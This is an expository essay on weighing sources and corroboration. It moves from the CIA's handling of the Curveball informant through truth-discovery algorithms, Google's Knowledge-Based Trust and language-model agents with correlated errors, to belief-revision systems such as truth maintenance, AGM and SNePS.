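The CIA's analysts knew of the doubts about Curveball that arose before the estimate, but gave more weight to the content of his reports. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that specialists already thought biological weapons programmes were moving from large fixed factories to smaller, mobile ones. He called this "a built-in bias" that made Curveball's story appealing.

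A source gains credibility by making an expected claim, as in the experiments by Collins and colleagues, but the analysts counted their expectation twice. They trusted Curveball because they expected Iraq to have resumed production, and his reports then made them nearly certain that it had.

On 19 December 2002, the two sides met at the CIA. The group chief from the division that dealt with the handling service argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his story had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful after he gained the right to stay in his new country. An analyst from the agency's weapons intelligence centre replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the Deputy Director of Central Intelligence, had called the meeting. The next day he drafted a summary with five reasons for believing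 Curveball:

| Reason in the summary | What it was evidence of |
|---|---|
| His reporting was detailed and technical | He had engineering knowledge |
| Technical intelligence confirmed facilities he described | The buildings existed |
| UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents on "mobile fermentation" | Iraq had considered the idea by the mid-1990s |
| American contractors had replicated his design, and it worked | Such a plant was possible |
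| A second émigré had described a mobile facility filling munitions | Another person told a similar story |

None of these reasons establishes that Curveball had worked on such a programme, and the fourth may not have been true. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg concluded that the contractors had never built a replica and had apparently produced only drawings.

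The analysts misjudged how strongly the satellite images supported Curveball's account. As the group chief objected at the meeting, a liar who had once visited the sites could have described the buildings just as well. A match between Curveball's account and an image therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Another image showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers used, as two foreign intelligence services pointed out in 2001. The wall was much more likely to be there if his account was false than if it was true. The analysts set it aside, speculating that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive American satellites. Once they allowed this explanation, hardly any picture of the site could have counted against his account.

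Iraq had a long record of deception, so the explanation was not absurd. But even the case for deception relied partly on Curveball. He had said the mobile plants used letters as codes for the agents they made, and his claim was one of six reports the agencies gave the Senate committee as evidence of Iraqi code words.

### Agreement that was not independent

In the estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball's hundred or so reports, they had one report each from three other people. One was an asylum seeker whose June 2001 report described transportable facilities at an armaments factory. He withdrew the claim in October 2003. Another reported fermentation units on trucks and rail cars. The third came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, and Defense HUMINT had already issued a notice in May 2002 that he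 was a fabricator. His report described mobile research laboratories, not production plants, and he did not know what research they did.

The commission found no evidence that the exile group had coached Curveball, so the sources may not have copied one another. They were still not conditionally independent, because of how the agencies chose which reports to believe. Several other people had said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. If ten informants know nothing and answer at random, about five will say that the weapons exist. An analyst who keeps those reports and discards the rest will have about five reports that agree, whether or not the weapons exist.

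The agreement of foreign services was weak for a different reason: services that had read the same man's reports could agree about them without adding any evidence. McLaughlin's assistant noted that the services at a 2001 meeting had all judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. But at least one other service was also receiving his reports, and in January 2003 the CIA's station in the handling service's country warned that no service had been able to verify them. The Silberman-Robb Commission saw a similar risk in the President's daily briefing, where repeated articles could look like confirmation even if they all relied on one source.

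Curveball's reports also influenced other parts of the estimate. The agencies pointed to a vaccine institute near Baghdad as a possible weapons site, partly because of a report that scientists there had tested agents from the mobile plants. Chemical weapons specialists had been coming to think that Iraq had little of a chemical programme. One of them told the commission that Curveball's reports "pushed" them the other way, because a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The Los Angeles Times, in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, pointed out that he had claimed no inside knowledge of chemical weapons.

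Both inquiries call this "layering", building one judgement on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. If the probability that Iraq has biological weapons is 0.7, and the probability that it has chemical weapons is 0.9 if it has biological ones and 0.4 if it does not, the overall probability of chemical weapons is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. An analyst who treats the biological weapons as certain gets 0.9. An analyst who then takes the chemical weapons estimate as confirmation of the biological one has also counted Curveball's reporting twice.

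### How the doubts got lost

In the estimate, the agencies described Curveball as a defector they considered "credible". According to the commission, they apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. That meaning is close to the Admiralty Code's, but readers unfamiliar with the code would have taken the word as a judgement of the man.

Curveball's claims then went into the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell gave to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. Powell and his staff had spent days removing doubtful material, but nobody told him that Curveball's reliability was in doubt. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin, and also mentioned the problem to Tenet the night before the speech. Both deny that he warned them. The commission could not fully settle the dispute, but it found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers put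 it in writing and as it moved up the CIA.

Some officers also underestimated how much depended on Curveball. When the division chief first heard that Curveball might be a fabricator, he thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. Many analysts outside the CIA knew how important Curveball was but had not heard the doubts about him. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA had withheld information about his reliability from analysts who needed it.

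### What the inquiries recommended

A warning about a source can fail even after an agency issues it, as happened with the exile group's source. Defense HUMINT published a notice calling him a fabricator but did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice, and they could not always tell from a report who its source was. His claims reappeared in intelligence papers two months later, and then in the estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not realize that one of its claims came from this source.

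The commission wanted agencies to reissue every report from a fabricator with a warning or recall notice, and Defense HUMINT had begun to do this by 2005. The CIA's director was also working on a system to link original reports to later notices and corrections. The commission noted that the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which sources a finished paper had used, so they could not easily correct papers that relied on a bad one. It also wanted readers of intelligence to see more clearly how the agencies rated a source's integrity, but it did not want to limit those readers to reports from fully vetted sources.

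The Senate committee put more emphasis on what analysts tell policymakers, saying that analysts should separate what they know, what they don't know and what they think. It also thought the agencies gave too much weight to the risk of sharing information about sources and too little to the risk of leaving analysts uninformed.

### Would two scores have helped?

A separate source score would have shown readers of the estimate that a central claim came from someone nobody had properly checked. Its effect can be estimated with the earlier model, in which a source is either always right or uninformative. The belief in the mobile plants is r + (1 − r)h, where r is the probability that Curveball was truthful, given all that he had said, and h is the probability of the plants without his reports. With invented figures, the results are:

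| r | Belief if h = 0.5 | Belief if h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A reader who took "credible" to mean an r of 0.9, and who would have put the chance that the plants existed at 50% without Curveball (h = 0.5), would have been 95% sure of them. Lowering r to 0.5 would have reduced this to 75%, which is short of the certainty that "has" implies. But if worthless corroboration had already raised h to 0.8, the reader would have been 80% sure even with no trust in Curveball. An accurate source score therefore could not have corrected for bad evidence in the fit score.

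The source score could also have been wrong. Under Defense HUMINT's practice, the analysts' approval of Curveball's story could have set his grade, so he might have received a B. This happened to the exile group's source, whose report described him as "considered reliable" although the officer who questioned him thought that someone had coached him. A second score adds nothing if it copies the first or never reaches the reader.

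Separate scores for credibility and coherence would not necessarily have changed the minds of the CIA's own analysts, who had both kinds of information and treated the coherence of Curveball's reports as an answer to doubts about him. They would have needed a rule requiring someone to check the source when a report was coherent but nobody could vouch for the person who gave it. The commission thought the agencies' leaders should have pressed harder for access to Curveball, even if that damaged relations with the foreign intelligence service.

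Simple checks eventually discredited Curveball's account. In 2003, investigators in Iraq learned from his former supervisors that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began. Travel records later confirmed that he had been out of the country at the time of the 1998 accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA and Defense HUMINT then withdrew all his reports.

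## Knowledge-Based Trust, which scores websites by the facts they state

Defense HUMINT's officials judged Curveball by whether analysts found his reports credible. Some computer programs are designed to rate sources in much the same way, because a program that collects claims from millions of websites can't question the people behind them. In 2015 a team at Google rated websites this way on a very large scale and called the resulting score Knowledge-Based Trust.

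Programs of this kind try to solve a problem called truth discovery, in which many sources make conflicting claims and the program starts with no information about which claims are true or how reliable the sources are.

### Estimating truth and reliability from each other

A program given the right answers could measure each source's reliability by counting its mistakes, and if it were given the reliabilities instead, it could weigh the conflicting claims to find the most probable answers. Without either, it can start from a guess about the reliabilities, use them to estimate the answers, use the answers to correct the reliabilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much. This method goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who used it on medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer made mistakes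 about patients when the true answers were unavailable.

Suppose four travel websites answer three yes-or-no questions about a museum:

| Website | Open on Mondays? | Free entry? | Café? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | no | yes |
| X | yes | no | yes |
| Y | yes | yes | no |
| Z | no | no | no |

In a simple version of Dawid and Skene's model, each website has one reliability, the probability that any given answer is right. The program starts every website at 0.8 and treats yes and no as equally likely. Each website's answer then raises the odds that the answer is right by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

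In the first round, three websites say the museum opens on Mondays and one says it doesn't. The odds that it opens on Mondays are 4 × 4 × 4 / 4 = 16, which is a probability of 0.94. "No free entry" also gets 0.94, and the café question is tied, so each answer gets 0.5. A website's new reliability is the average probability of its answers. W and X get (0.94 + 0.94 + 0.5)/3 = 0.79, while Y and Z get (0.94 + 0.06 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5.

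In the second round, Y and Z have no influence, because a reliability of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1. W and X each multiply the odds by about 3.9, so all three of their answers reach odds of about 15, or a probability of about 0.94.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a café | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Reliability of W and X | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Reliability of Y and Z | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

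Further rounds push the scores of W and X towards 1 and those of Y and Z towards one third. The loop has broken the tie about the café in favour of W and X, without any new evidence about it, because they agreed with the majority on the other two questions. This inference is sensible if the websites make their mistakes independently.

The two kinds of score are not independent, however. W's reliability of 0.94 is the average of the probabilities of its three answers, and those probabilities come from the reliabilities of the websites that gave the answers. A reader who sees "café: 0.94, from a website with a reliability of 0.94" and takes the second figure as a further reason to believe the first would be counting the same agreement twice.

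### A mirror image that fits equally well

Now suppose that the truth is the opposite on every question, so the museum closes on Mondays, entry is free and there is no café. Suppose also that each website's reliability is 1 − r instead of r, so W and X are nearly always wrong. A website with a reliability of 0.1 answers "yes" 90% of the time when the truth is no, just as a website with a reliability of 0.9 does when the truth is yes. Every answer in the table is therefore as probable on the reversed account as on the original one, and adding more websites or questions of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

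The starting guess determines which websites the program trusts. If the program starts every website at 0.2 instead of 0.8, two rounds of the same loop give the café a probability of 0.06, W and X a reliability of 0.06, and Y and Z a reliability of 0.65. This is a practical example of the alternative-systems objection to coherentism.

Researchers avoid the reversed account by assuming that sources are better than chance. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, assume that people who label data for small payments have an average error rate below one half. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list other common assumptions, such as that every worker is right at least half the time, or that one particular worker is. These assumptions are usually plausible, but the answers alone can't confirm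 them.

Knowledge from outside the table can also help decide between the two accounts. Suppose W and X have a reliability of 0.9, and a visitor finds the museum open on a Monday. The four websites' answers to that question are then 81 times as probable on the original account as on the reversed one, because W and X contribute 0.9 × 0.9 on the original account and 0.1 × 0.1 on the reversed one, while Y and Z cancel out. Knowing that most museums charge for entry would also help, but less.

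Even the assumption that sources are better than chance is not always enough. Bonald and Combes give the example of one perfect labeller among others who all guess. The perfect labeller agrees with each guesser half the time, which is also how often the guessers agree with one another, so the labels don't show which labeller is perfect. Two perfect labellers can be identified because they always agree with each other.

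The reversal is exact only for yes-or-no questions. If a question has ten possible wrong answers, websites that are nearly always wrong should scatter among them, so frequent agreement on one answer is evidence that it is true. Lewis makes the same argument about false witnesses, and both versions require the sources to be independent.

### How Google's system worked

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) defined a website's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct, so stating few facts does not lower a site's score. Search engines had long judged web pages partly by links. Google's PageRank, for example, gives a page a high rank if many pages link to it, especially pages that rank highly themselves. Dong and colleagues argued that this mostly measures popularity.

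Knowledge-Based Trust used 16 programs called extractors to identify what websites state and record it as triples such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Extractors make mistakes far more often than websites do, so counting every wrong triple against the website would give many good websites low scores.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan and two give no nationality. The extractors misread some pages and together return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. The two answers therefore tie in a model that treats each pairing of a page and an extractor as a separate source.

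Knowledge-Based Trust adds a step that estimates what each page states, based on how often each extractor finds what is on a page and how often it returns something that isn't there. On one of the pages that state "Kenya", for instance, only a poor extractor returns "USA", while two extractors that rarely miss anything return "Kenya", so the probability that the page states "USA" is close to 0. After this step, the count is four pages for "USA" and two for "Kenya". If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the odds of the value it states by 0.6/(0.4/10) = 15, and "USA" ends with a probability of 0.995.

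The full system repeatedly estimates, in turn, what the pages state, which values are true, how accurate each website is and how good each extractor is. A website's score is the average probability that its facts are true, weighted by the probability that the website really states them.

The system also has to decide what counts as one source. The extractors found only one triple on each of more than a billion pages, which is too little to judge a page by. The system can therefore merge small pages from the same website, or treat a website's statements about birthdays as a separate source if there are enough of them. It handles Goldman's problem of how broadly to describe a belief-forming process by setting a minimum source size, which is five triples by default.

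### Starting from an existing knowledge base

Dong and colleagues tried two ways to set each website's initial accuracy. One gave every website an accuracy of 0.8. The other set it by how many of the website's triples were correct according to labels based mainly on Freebase, a large database of facts that people had built together.

The Knowledge-Based Trust paper measured the average squared gap between the system's probability for a triple and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Separating extraction errors from website errors reduced the gap from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting from the Freebase labels as well reduced it to 0.054, a larger improvement than separating the errors gave.

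Some of that improvement may be circular, because the labels that set the starting accuracies were also used for the test. With these starting values, the source score initially measures agreement with Freebase. A triple counted as true if it was in Freebase and as false if Freebase gave only other values for the same property. A website that correctly listed a person's second child would be marked wrong if Freebase listed only one.

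### The scale, and the comparison with links

The 2.8 billion facts mentioned in the paper's summary were triples that the extractors had produced, and many were false. The team could label 1.3 billion of them true or false, and only 11.5% of those were true. Some errors were obvious, such as athletes who weighed more than 1,000 pounds.

The triples came from more than two billion pages on 26 million websites. Dong and colleagues considered a score usable if the system appeared to have extracted at least five triples correctly from the page or website. About 119 million pages (6%) and 5.6 million websites (a fifth) met that standard.

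In a random sample of 2,000 websites, the new score was almost unrelated to PageRank. The team then looked closely at two groups in which the scores differed:

- They checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand, and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the rest failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films stated over and over that a film was in Hindi.
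- Of 15 popular gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust.

The results suggest that the score identifies accurate websites that few people link to. They are weaker evidence of how many websites the score misjudges, because the team had no independent measure of quality for the whole sample.

Google does not appear to have used the score in its search results. In March 2015, Google's John Mueller said Knowledge-Based Trust was only a research paper, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015). In September 2019, Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, wrote that Google's systems cannot verify accuracy and rely on signals of relevance and authority, as Search Engine Land's *Content accuracy is not a ranking factor* reports. One example Google gives of such a signal is the number of good pages that link to a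 page.

### When copied errors win

The loop's answer about the museum's café depended on W and X being independent. If X had copied everything from W, it would add no evidence, and without X the vote would be two to one against that answer. Each of the remaining three websites would also have been outvoted once, so the loop would have no basis for rating W above the other two.

Copying is common on the web, and Knowledge-Based Trust did not allow for it, because nobody had found a way to detect copying among billions of pages. For smaller collections a method did exist. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, explain it with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

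| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added an error of its own. A majority vote among the first three sources gives the right employer for everyone except Carey, for whom they tie. When sources 4 and 5 are included, the majority is wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

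The method works because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one. Suppose every source is right 60% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries and answers the rest independently. The probability that two sources share the right answer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if they are independent and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.55 if one copies the other. For a shared wrong answer, the probabilities are 0.4 × 0.4/10 = 0.016 and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.32. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 1.5, a shared wrong answer by about 20, and a disagreement by 0.2.

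To use these figures, the program needs to know which answers are wrong, and the copiers may already have distorted that judgement. The table below shows the combined factor for two pairs of sources, first with the real answers and then with the answers of the majority:

| Answers taken as true | Sources 1 and 2 (independent) | Sources 3 and 4 (copying) |
|---|---|---|
| The real ones | 0.14 | about 19,000 |
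| The majority's | 25 | 8.5 |

A program that accepted the majority's answers before looking for copying would flag the wrong pair, because sources 3 and 4 would appear to share only right answers, while sources 1 and 2 would appear to share two errors. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's program therefore looks for copying from the first round, when it still treats each value as possibly true or false. It then reduces a source's vote for a value by the probability that the source copied it.

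The researchers tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed 1,263 computer science books with their authors, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A majority vote gave the correct authors for 71% of those 100. Allowing for the accuracy of each bookstore raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and allowing for both raised it to 87%.

Shared errors do not reveal every source that copies. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then have few errors to share. The copied answers are mostly right, but the program still treats them as independent confirmation and becomes too confident. The same problem arises with W and X, which share no answer that the loop rejects, so their shared answers would give only weak evidence of copying.

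### Language models as judges and as sources

Some recent methods use a language model to choose between conflicting claims. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave a model the values that different sources listed for a book's authors, a film's directors or a flight's times, and asked which were correct. It did better than four older methods on all three collections. The model may have learned some of the answers in training, in which case it is partly an extra source. It also doesn't report how reliable each source is, so a user who later learns that a seller's listings were invented can't tell which answers depended on them.

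Other projects leave out source reliability. *CoVer* (2026), a method for checking claims, models agreement between pieces of evidence instead of the credibility of their sources. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how language models handle conflicting documents, treats all documents as equally reliable. In a preliminary experiment, asking a model to rate the documents' trustworthiness raised the score on a set of test questions from 85.03 to only 85.19. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) still estimates the reliability of sources and the truth of claims from each other. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, asks several sources and estimates their reliability from the answers.

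Language models can also be the sources, and many of them share an underlying model. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) collected answers from 13 agents, which were different configurations of only five language models. Six used Llama 3.2 and were right on 43% to 49% of 160 exam questions. Four used Qwen 2.5 and were right on 76% to 83%. A majority vote was right 62% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method only 50%, because it ranked the Llama agents as the most reliable. Its answers matched the most common answer among those six on almost 99% of the questions. The same implementation of the method beat the majority vote on simulated agents that erred independently, so the shared errors caused its poor result.

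Berti-Equille lets agents with the same underlying model share roughly one vote, which raised accuracy to 72%. This requires either a record of which model each agent uses or a count of how often agents agree, right or wrong. Looking for shared errors, as in the bookstore study, worked much worse. On another set of questions, Berti-Equille added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer, and accuracy was about 46% with that method and about 86% with a record of the underlying models. Once the added agents were in the majority, their errors looked like correct answers.

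On the exam questions, sharing a vote lowered accuracy in 84% of the randomly chosen sets of agents where the largest group was also the best, and raised it in 98% of the sets where the largest group was weaker than the rest. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but neither could distinguish the two situations. As in the museum example, agreement alone doesn't show whether the sources are right.

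A few known answers solved most of the problem, but only when used to measure the agents directly. Giving the loop the correct answers to up to 20% of the exam questions changed its accuracy on the rest by at most 0.1 percentage points, because each answer added a single observation to an agent's record. Using 20 known answers to pick the best single agent gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the shared vote.

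## Reasoning programs that record where each belief came from

A program that holds a set of beliefs will eventually receive information that contradicts some of them. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. A program can derive from these that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, the program must give up at least one entry, but logic doesn't determine which.

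Two research traditions have dealt with this problem. Computer scientists built truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each belief. Philosophers and logicians developed theories that consider only the set of beliefs and a ranking of their importance. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, was amazed to find that almost no publication in one tradition cited the other.

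### Storing the reasons

The computer scientist Jon Doyle described his truth maintenance system in 1979. It works within a larger reasoning program and labels each claim "in" if the program currently believes it and "out" if not. Each stored reason lists the claims that must be in, the claims that must be out, and the conclusion. The reason for "the bird is white" lists the four entries as claims that must be in. A default assumption, such as "the bakery is open unless it is a holiday", lists "it is a holiday" as a claim that must be out.

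When a user withdraws a claim, the system follows the stored reasons forward and marks as "out" any conclusion that has no other reason. Suppose the traveller believes the bakery is open both because it is market day and because the baker said so. If the market moves to another day, the belief stays "in", because the baker's word still supports it. The system marks two beliefs as "out" if their only support is each other, because every chain of reasons has to end in something the system holds without further support. In the belief graph, by contrast, two such beliefs raise each other's confidence.

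Stored reasons also make it easier to trace a contradiction. Shapiro imagines a program that has accepted 100 entries when entry 101 reveals a contradiction. A program without stored reasons might withdraw entry 100, then entry 99, and so on until the contradiction disappears. If the fault lay in entry 3, the program would have to withdraw 98 entries. A truth maintenance system uses the stored reasons to directly identify the entries that produced the contradiction.

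This gives the program a list of beliefs that might be wrong, but it still has to choose which one to give up. Doyle's system gave up only default assumptions. The four swan entries are ordinary claims, so it would have left the contradiction in place. Other systems showed the list to the user, who chose.

### Ranking the beliefs

The other tradition starts from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM theory its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the dominant theory of belief revision. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a logically closed set, which contains everything that follows from its members.

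In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992, first published in 1990), Gärdenfors distinguishes three kinds of belief change. Expansion adds a belief. Revision adds a belief that contradicts earlier ones and removes enough of them to restore consistency. Contraction removes a belief without replacing it, as when a scientist discovers that a measuring instrument was faulty.

In each case the believer should lose as little as possible and give up the least important beliefs first. AGM theorists call this order of importance epistemic entrenchment. If "all European swans are white" ranks below the other three entries, the program gives it up and keeps the rest.

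The theory doesn't specify where the ranking comes from. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, notes that a belief might rank higher because it is more specific, more recent, longer established or more probable, or because it comes from a better authority. A single ranking therefore hides how much the source contributed, just as a single credence does.

Writers on belief revision call AGM a "coherence" theory and Doyle's approach a "foundations" theory. Here "coherence" mostly means staying consistent and changing as little as possible. It can't usefully mean mutual support, because in a logically closed set every belief follows from the others. For example, a set that contains "the bridge is closed" and "the bakery is open" also contains "if the bakery is open, the bridge is closed", because ordinary logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its second half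 is true. That statement and "the bakery is open" together imply "the bridge is closed", although the bakery has nothing to do with the bridge.

*Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with logically closed sets of beliefs. It suggests that only coherence among beliefs not derived from others matters for justification. To measure that coherence, a program has to record which beliefs it derived.

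### Should a believer remember the reasons?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people had good reason not to keep records of where their beliefs came from. Harman (1984) pointed out that the mind is finite, so filling it with the logical consequences of one's beliefs would waste time and space. From this he drew the principle, in his 1986 book *Change in View*, that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" (quoted in Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022, *In Defense of Clutter*). Limited memory is also a reason not to store every reason for a belief, since a person may never need several of them again.

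Harman also cited experiments in which people kept a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. He inferred that people don't keep track of their reasons. If rational belief required keeping track of them, most ordinary beliefs would be irrational, so Harman concluded that it is rational to keep a belief until there is a special reason to doubt it.

*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the more intuitive view that it is irrational to keep a belief after its evidence has been discredited. According to the paper, Harman's own theory implies this, because it requires people to drop a belief once they conclude that their grounds for it were bad. But people can do this only if they remember which evidence each belief came from.

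Gärdenfors argued against keeping track of the sources of beliefs. He called it "intellectually extremely costly" and thought the benefit small because people rarely have to withdraw a justification.

He also argued that a ranking can preserve reasons indirectly. Suppose a person believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. The person then gives up the belief in rain. Two weaker beliefs are now in competition:

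- It is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat.
- It is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat.

The beliefs "if it is not raining, Oscar is wearing his hat" and "if it is not raining, Oscar is not wearing his hat" together imply that it is raining, so a person who learns that it is not raining must give up at least one. If the second ranks higher, the person keeps it and gives up the first. The person must then also give up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat, because it implies the first. This ranking is right if rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat. If he wears it in all weathers, the first should rank higher.

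Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not compared how much computation the two approaches need. With ordinary reasons, a truth maintenance system's update time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much more slowly. Default assumptions can make the worst case exponential. But an entrenchment ranking stored in the known way also takes exponential time to examine, and a ranking that really contained all the reasons would need updating whenever they changed.

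A ranking may also fail to show the reasons for a belief when there is more than one. Gärdenfors discussed a definition on which A is a reason for B if giving up A also means giving up B. Suppose the traveller's belief that the bridge is closed rests on a neighbour's report and a road sign, either of which would be enough. Giving up one leaves the belief in place, so neither is a reason for it under this definition.

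del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The remaining choice is therefore a practical one, between two ways of representing the same revisions. Doyle thought reasons the more convenient, because a program that draws a new conclusion already has the reason for it, whereas it would have to work out how the conclusion changes the ranking.

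### SNePS, which ranks sources and claims

SNePS, a reasoning program from the State University of New York at Buffalo, combines stored reasons with rankings. *Implementing Integrity Constraints in an Existing Belief Revision System*, by Frances Johnson and Stuart Shapiro, describes the version that can choose by itself which belief to give up to resolve a contradiction.

SNePS gives each belief one or more origin sets. An origin set is a smallest known group of entries from which the belief follows, and an entry has itself as an origin set. When two beliefs contradict each other, the program merges their origin sets to list the entries that might be wrong.

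The program records the source of a claim as a separate belief. "Fran is smart" is one belief, and "the professor is the source of 'Fran is smart'" is another. A user can therefore correct the source without deleting the claim. Rankings such as "the professor is more credible than the nerd" are beliefs too, so users can add or change them while the program runs.

In Johnson and Shapiro's example, the program receives these claims:

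| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Holy book | Old people are smart |
| Professor | Graduate students are smart |
| Nerd | Jocks are not smart |
| Sexist | Women are not smart |
| Fran | Fran is an old female jock and a graduate student |

The program treats the holy book as more credible than the professor, the professor and Fran as more credible than the nerd, and the nerd as more credible than the sexist. When it derives both that Fran is smart and that she is not, it makes three lists of beliefs it could give up: the least credible, those involved in the most conflicts, and those that support the fewest other beliefs. It then picks the smallest non-empty group from among the lists and their overlaps. If that group contains only one belief and the user has switched on automatic revision, the program gives up that belief. Otherwise, the user decides what to give up.

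| | First conflict | Second conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Claims about old people, women and Fran | Claims about old people, graduate students, jocks and Fran |
| Least credible | Women | Jocks |
| In the most conflicts | All three | Jocks, Fran |
| Supports the fewest beliefs | Women, old people | Jocks, graduate students |
| Belief given up | Women are not smart | Jocks are not smart |

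The program ends up believing that Fran is smart, for two separate reasons. Both times, credibility and the other two lists pointed to the same culprit, but they can disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben each say they drove across the bridge today, and the program concludes from each claim that the bridge is open. Then a surveyor, whom the user ranks as more credible than either of them, says it is closed. Ann's and Ben's claims are both the least credible, so credibility alone doesn't single out one claim to give up. The surveyor's claim is in both conflicts and supports no other belief, so it is the only one on both of the other lists, and the program gives it up.

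The program could be right to accept Ann's and Ben's reports over the surveyor's. If their reports are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 4, together they have a ratio of 16, which outweighs a surveyor's report with a ratio of 9. But a surveyor's report with a ratio of 99 should win, and a ranking doesn't show how much better the surveyor is as a source. The program would also accept Ann's and Ben's reports if Ben had merely repeated Ann's story. Johnson and Shapiro suggest that giving up a well-ranked belief could be a sign that its source needs a new rating.

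SNePS ranks a claim with no recorded source above every claim that has one, so deleting the record of a poor source would raise the rank of its claims. The Admiralty Code instead has a separate grade for a source that nobody can assess. SNePS uses source rankings only after it finds a contradiction. If the traveller's neighbour turned out to be guessing and the user lowered the neighbour's rank, SNePS would keep the belief "the bridge is closed" until another belief contradicted it. The user could, however, use the source record to find the claim and withdraw it by hand.

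### Judging the claim and its source together

In the original AGM theory, revision always accepts new information. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Ferme and colleagues, 2001) constructs kinds of revision that can reject it. In *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (Ebrahimi, 2017), each input is a pair (p, s), where p is a claim and s is its source.

The function E gives each belief a value for how entrenched it is, and the function R gives each input a reliability value on the same scale. R depends on the claim as well as the source, because an expert in one field may know little about another. If one claim implies another, a source must be at least as reliable about the second as about the first. For example, a source's reliability value for "the bridge is closed or damaged" must be at least as high as its value for "the bridge is closed".

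The program adds a claim if its R is above the bottom of the scale. It removes a belief p at the request of a source s only if R(p, s) is greater than E(p). Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 and "the bridge is open" has an E of 2. A miller whose word on the bridge rates 1 says that it is not open. The program adds the miller's claim, because 1 is above 0, but keeps its old belief, because 1 is below 2. A neighbour rated 3 could have had the old belief removed. After hearing the miller, the program believes both that the bridge is open and that it is not. Ebrahimi uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other claim, so the rest of the beliefs remain usable.

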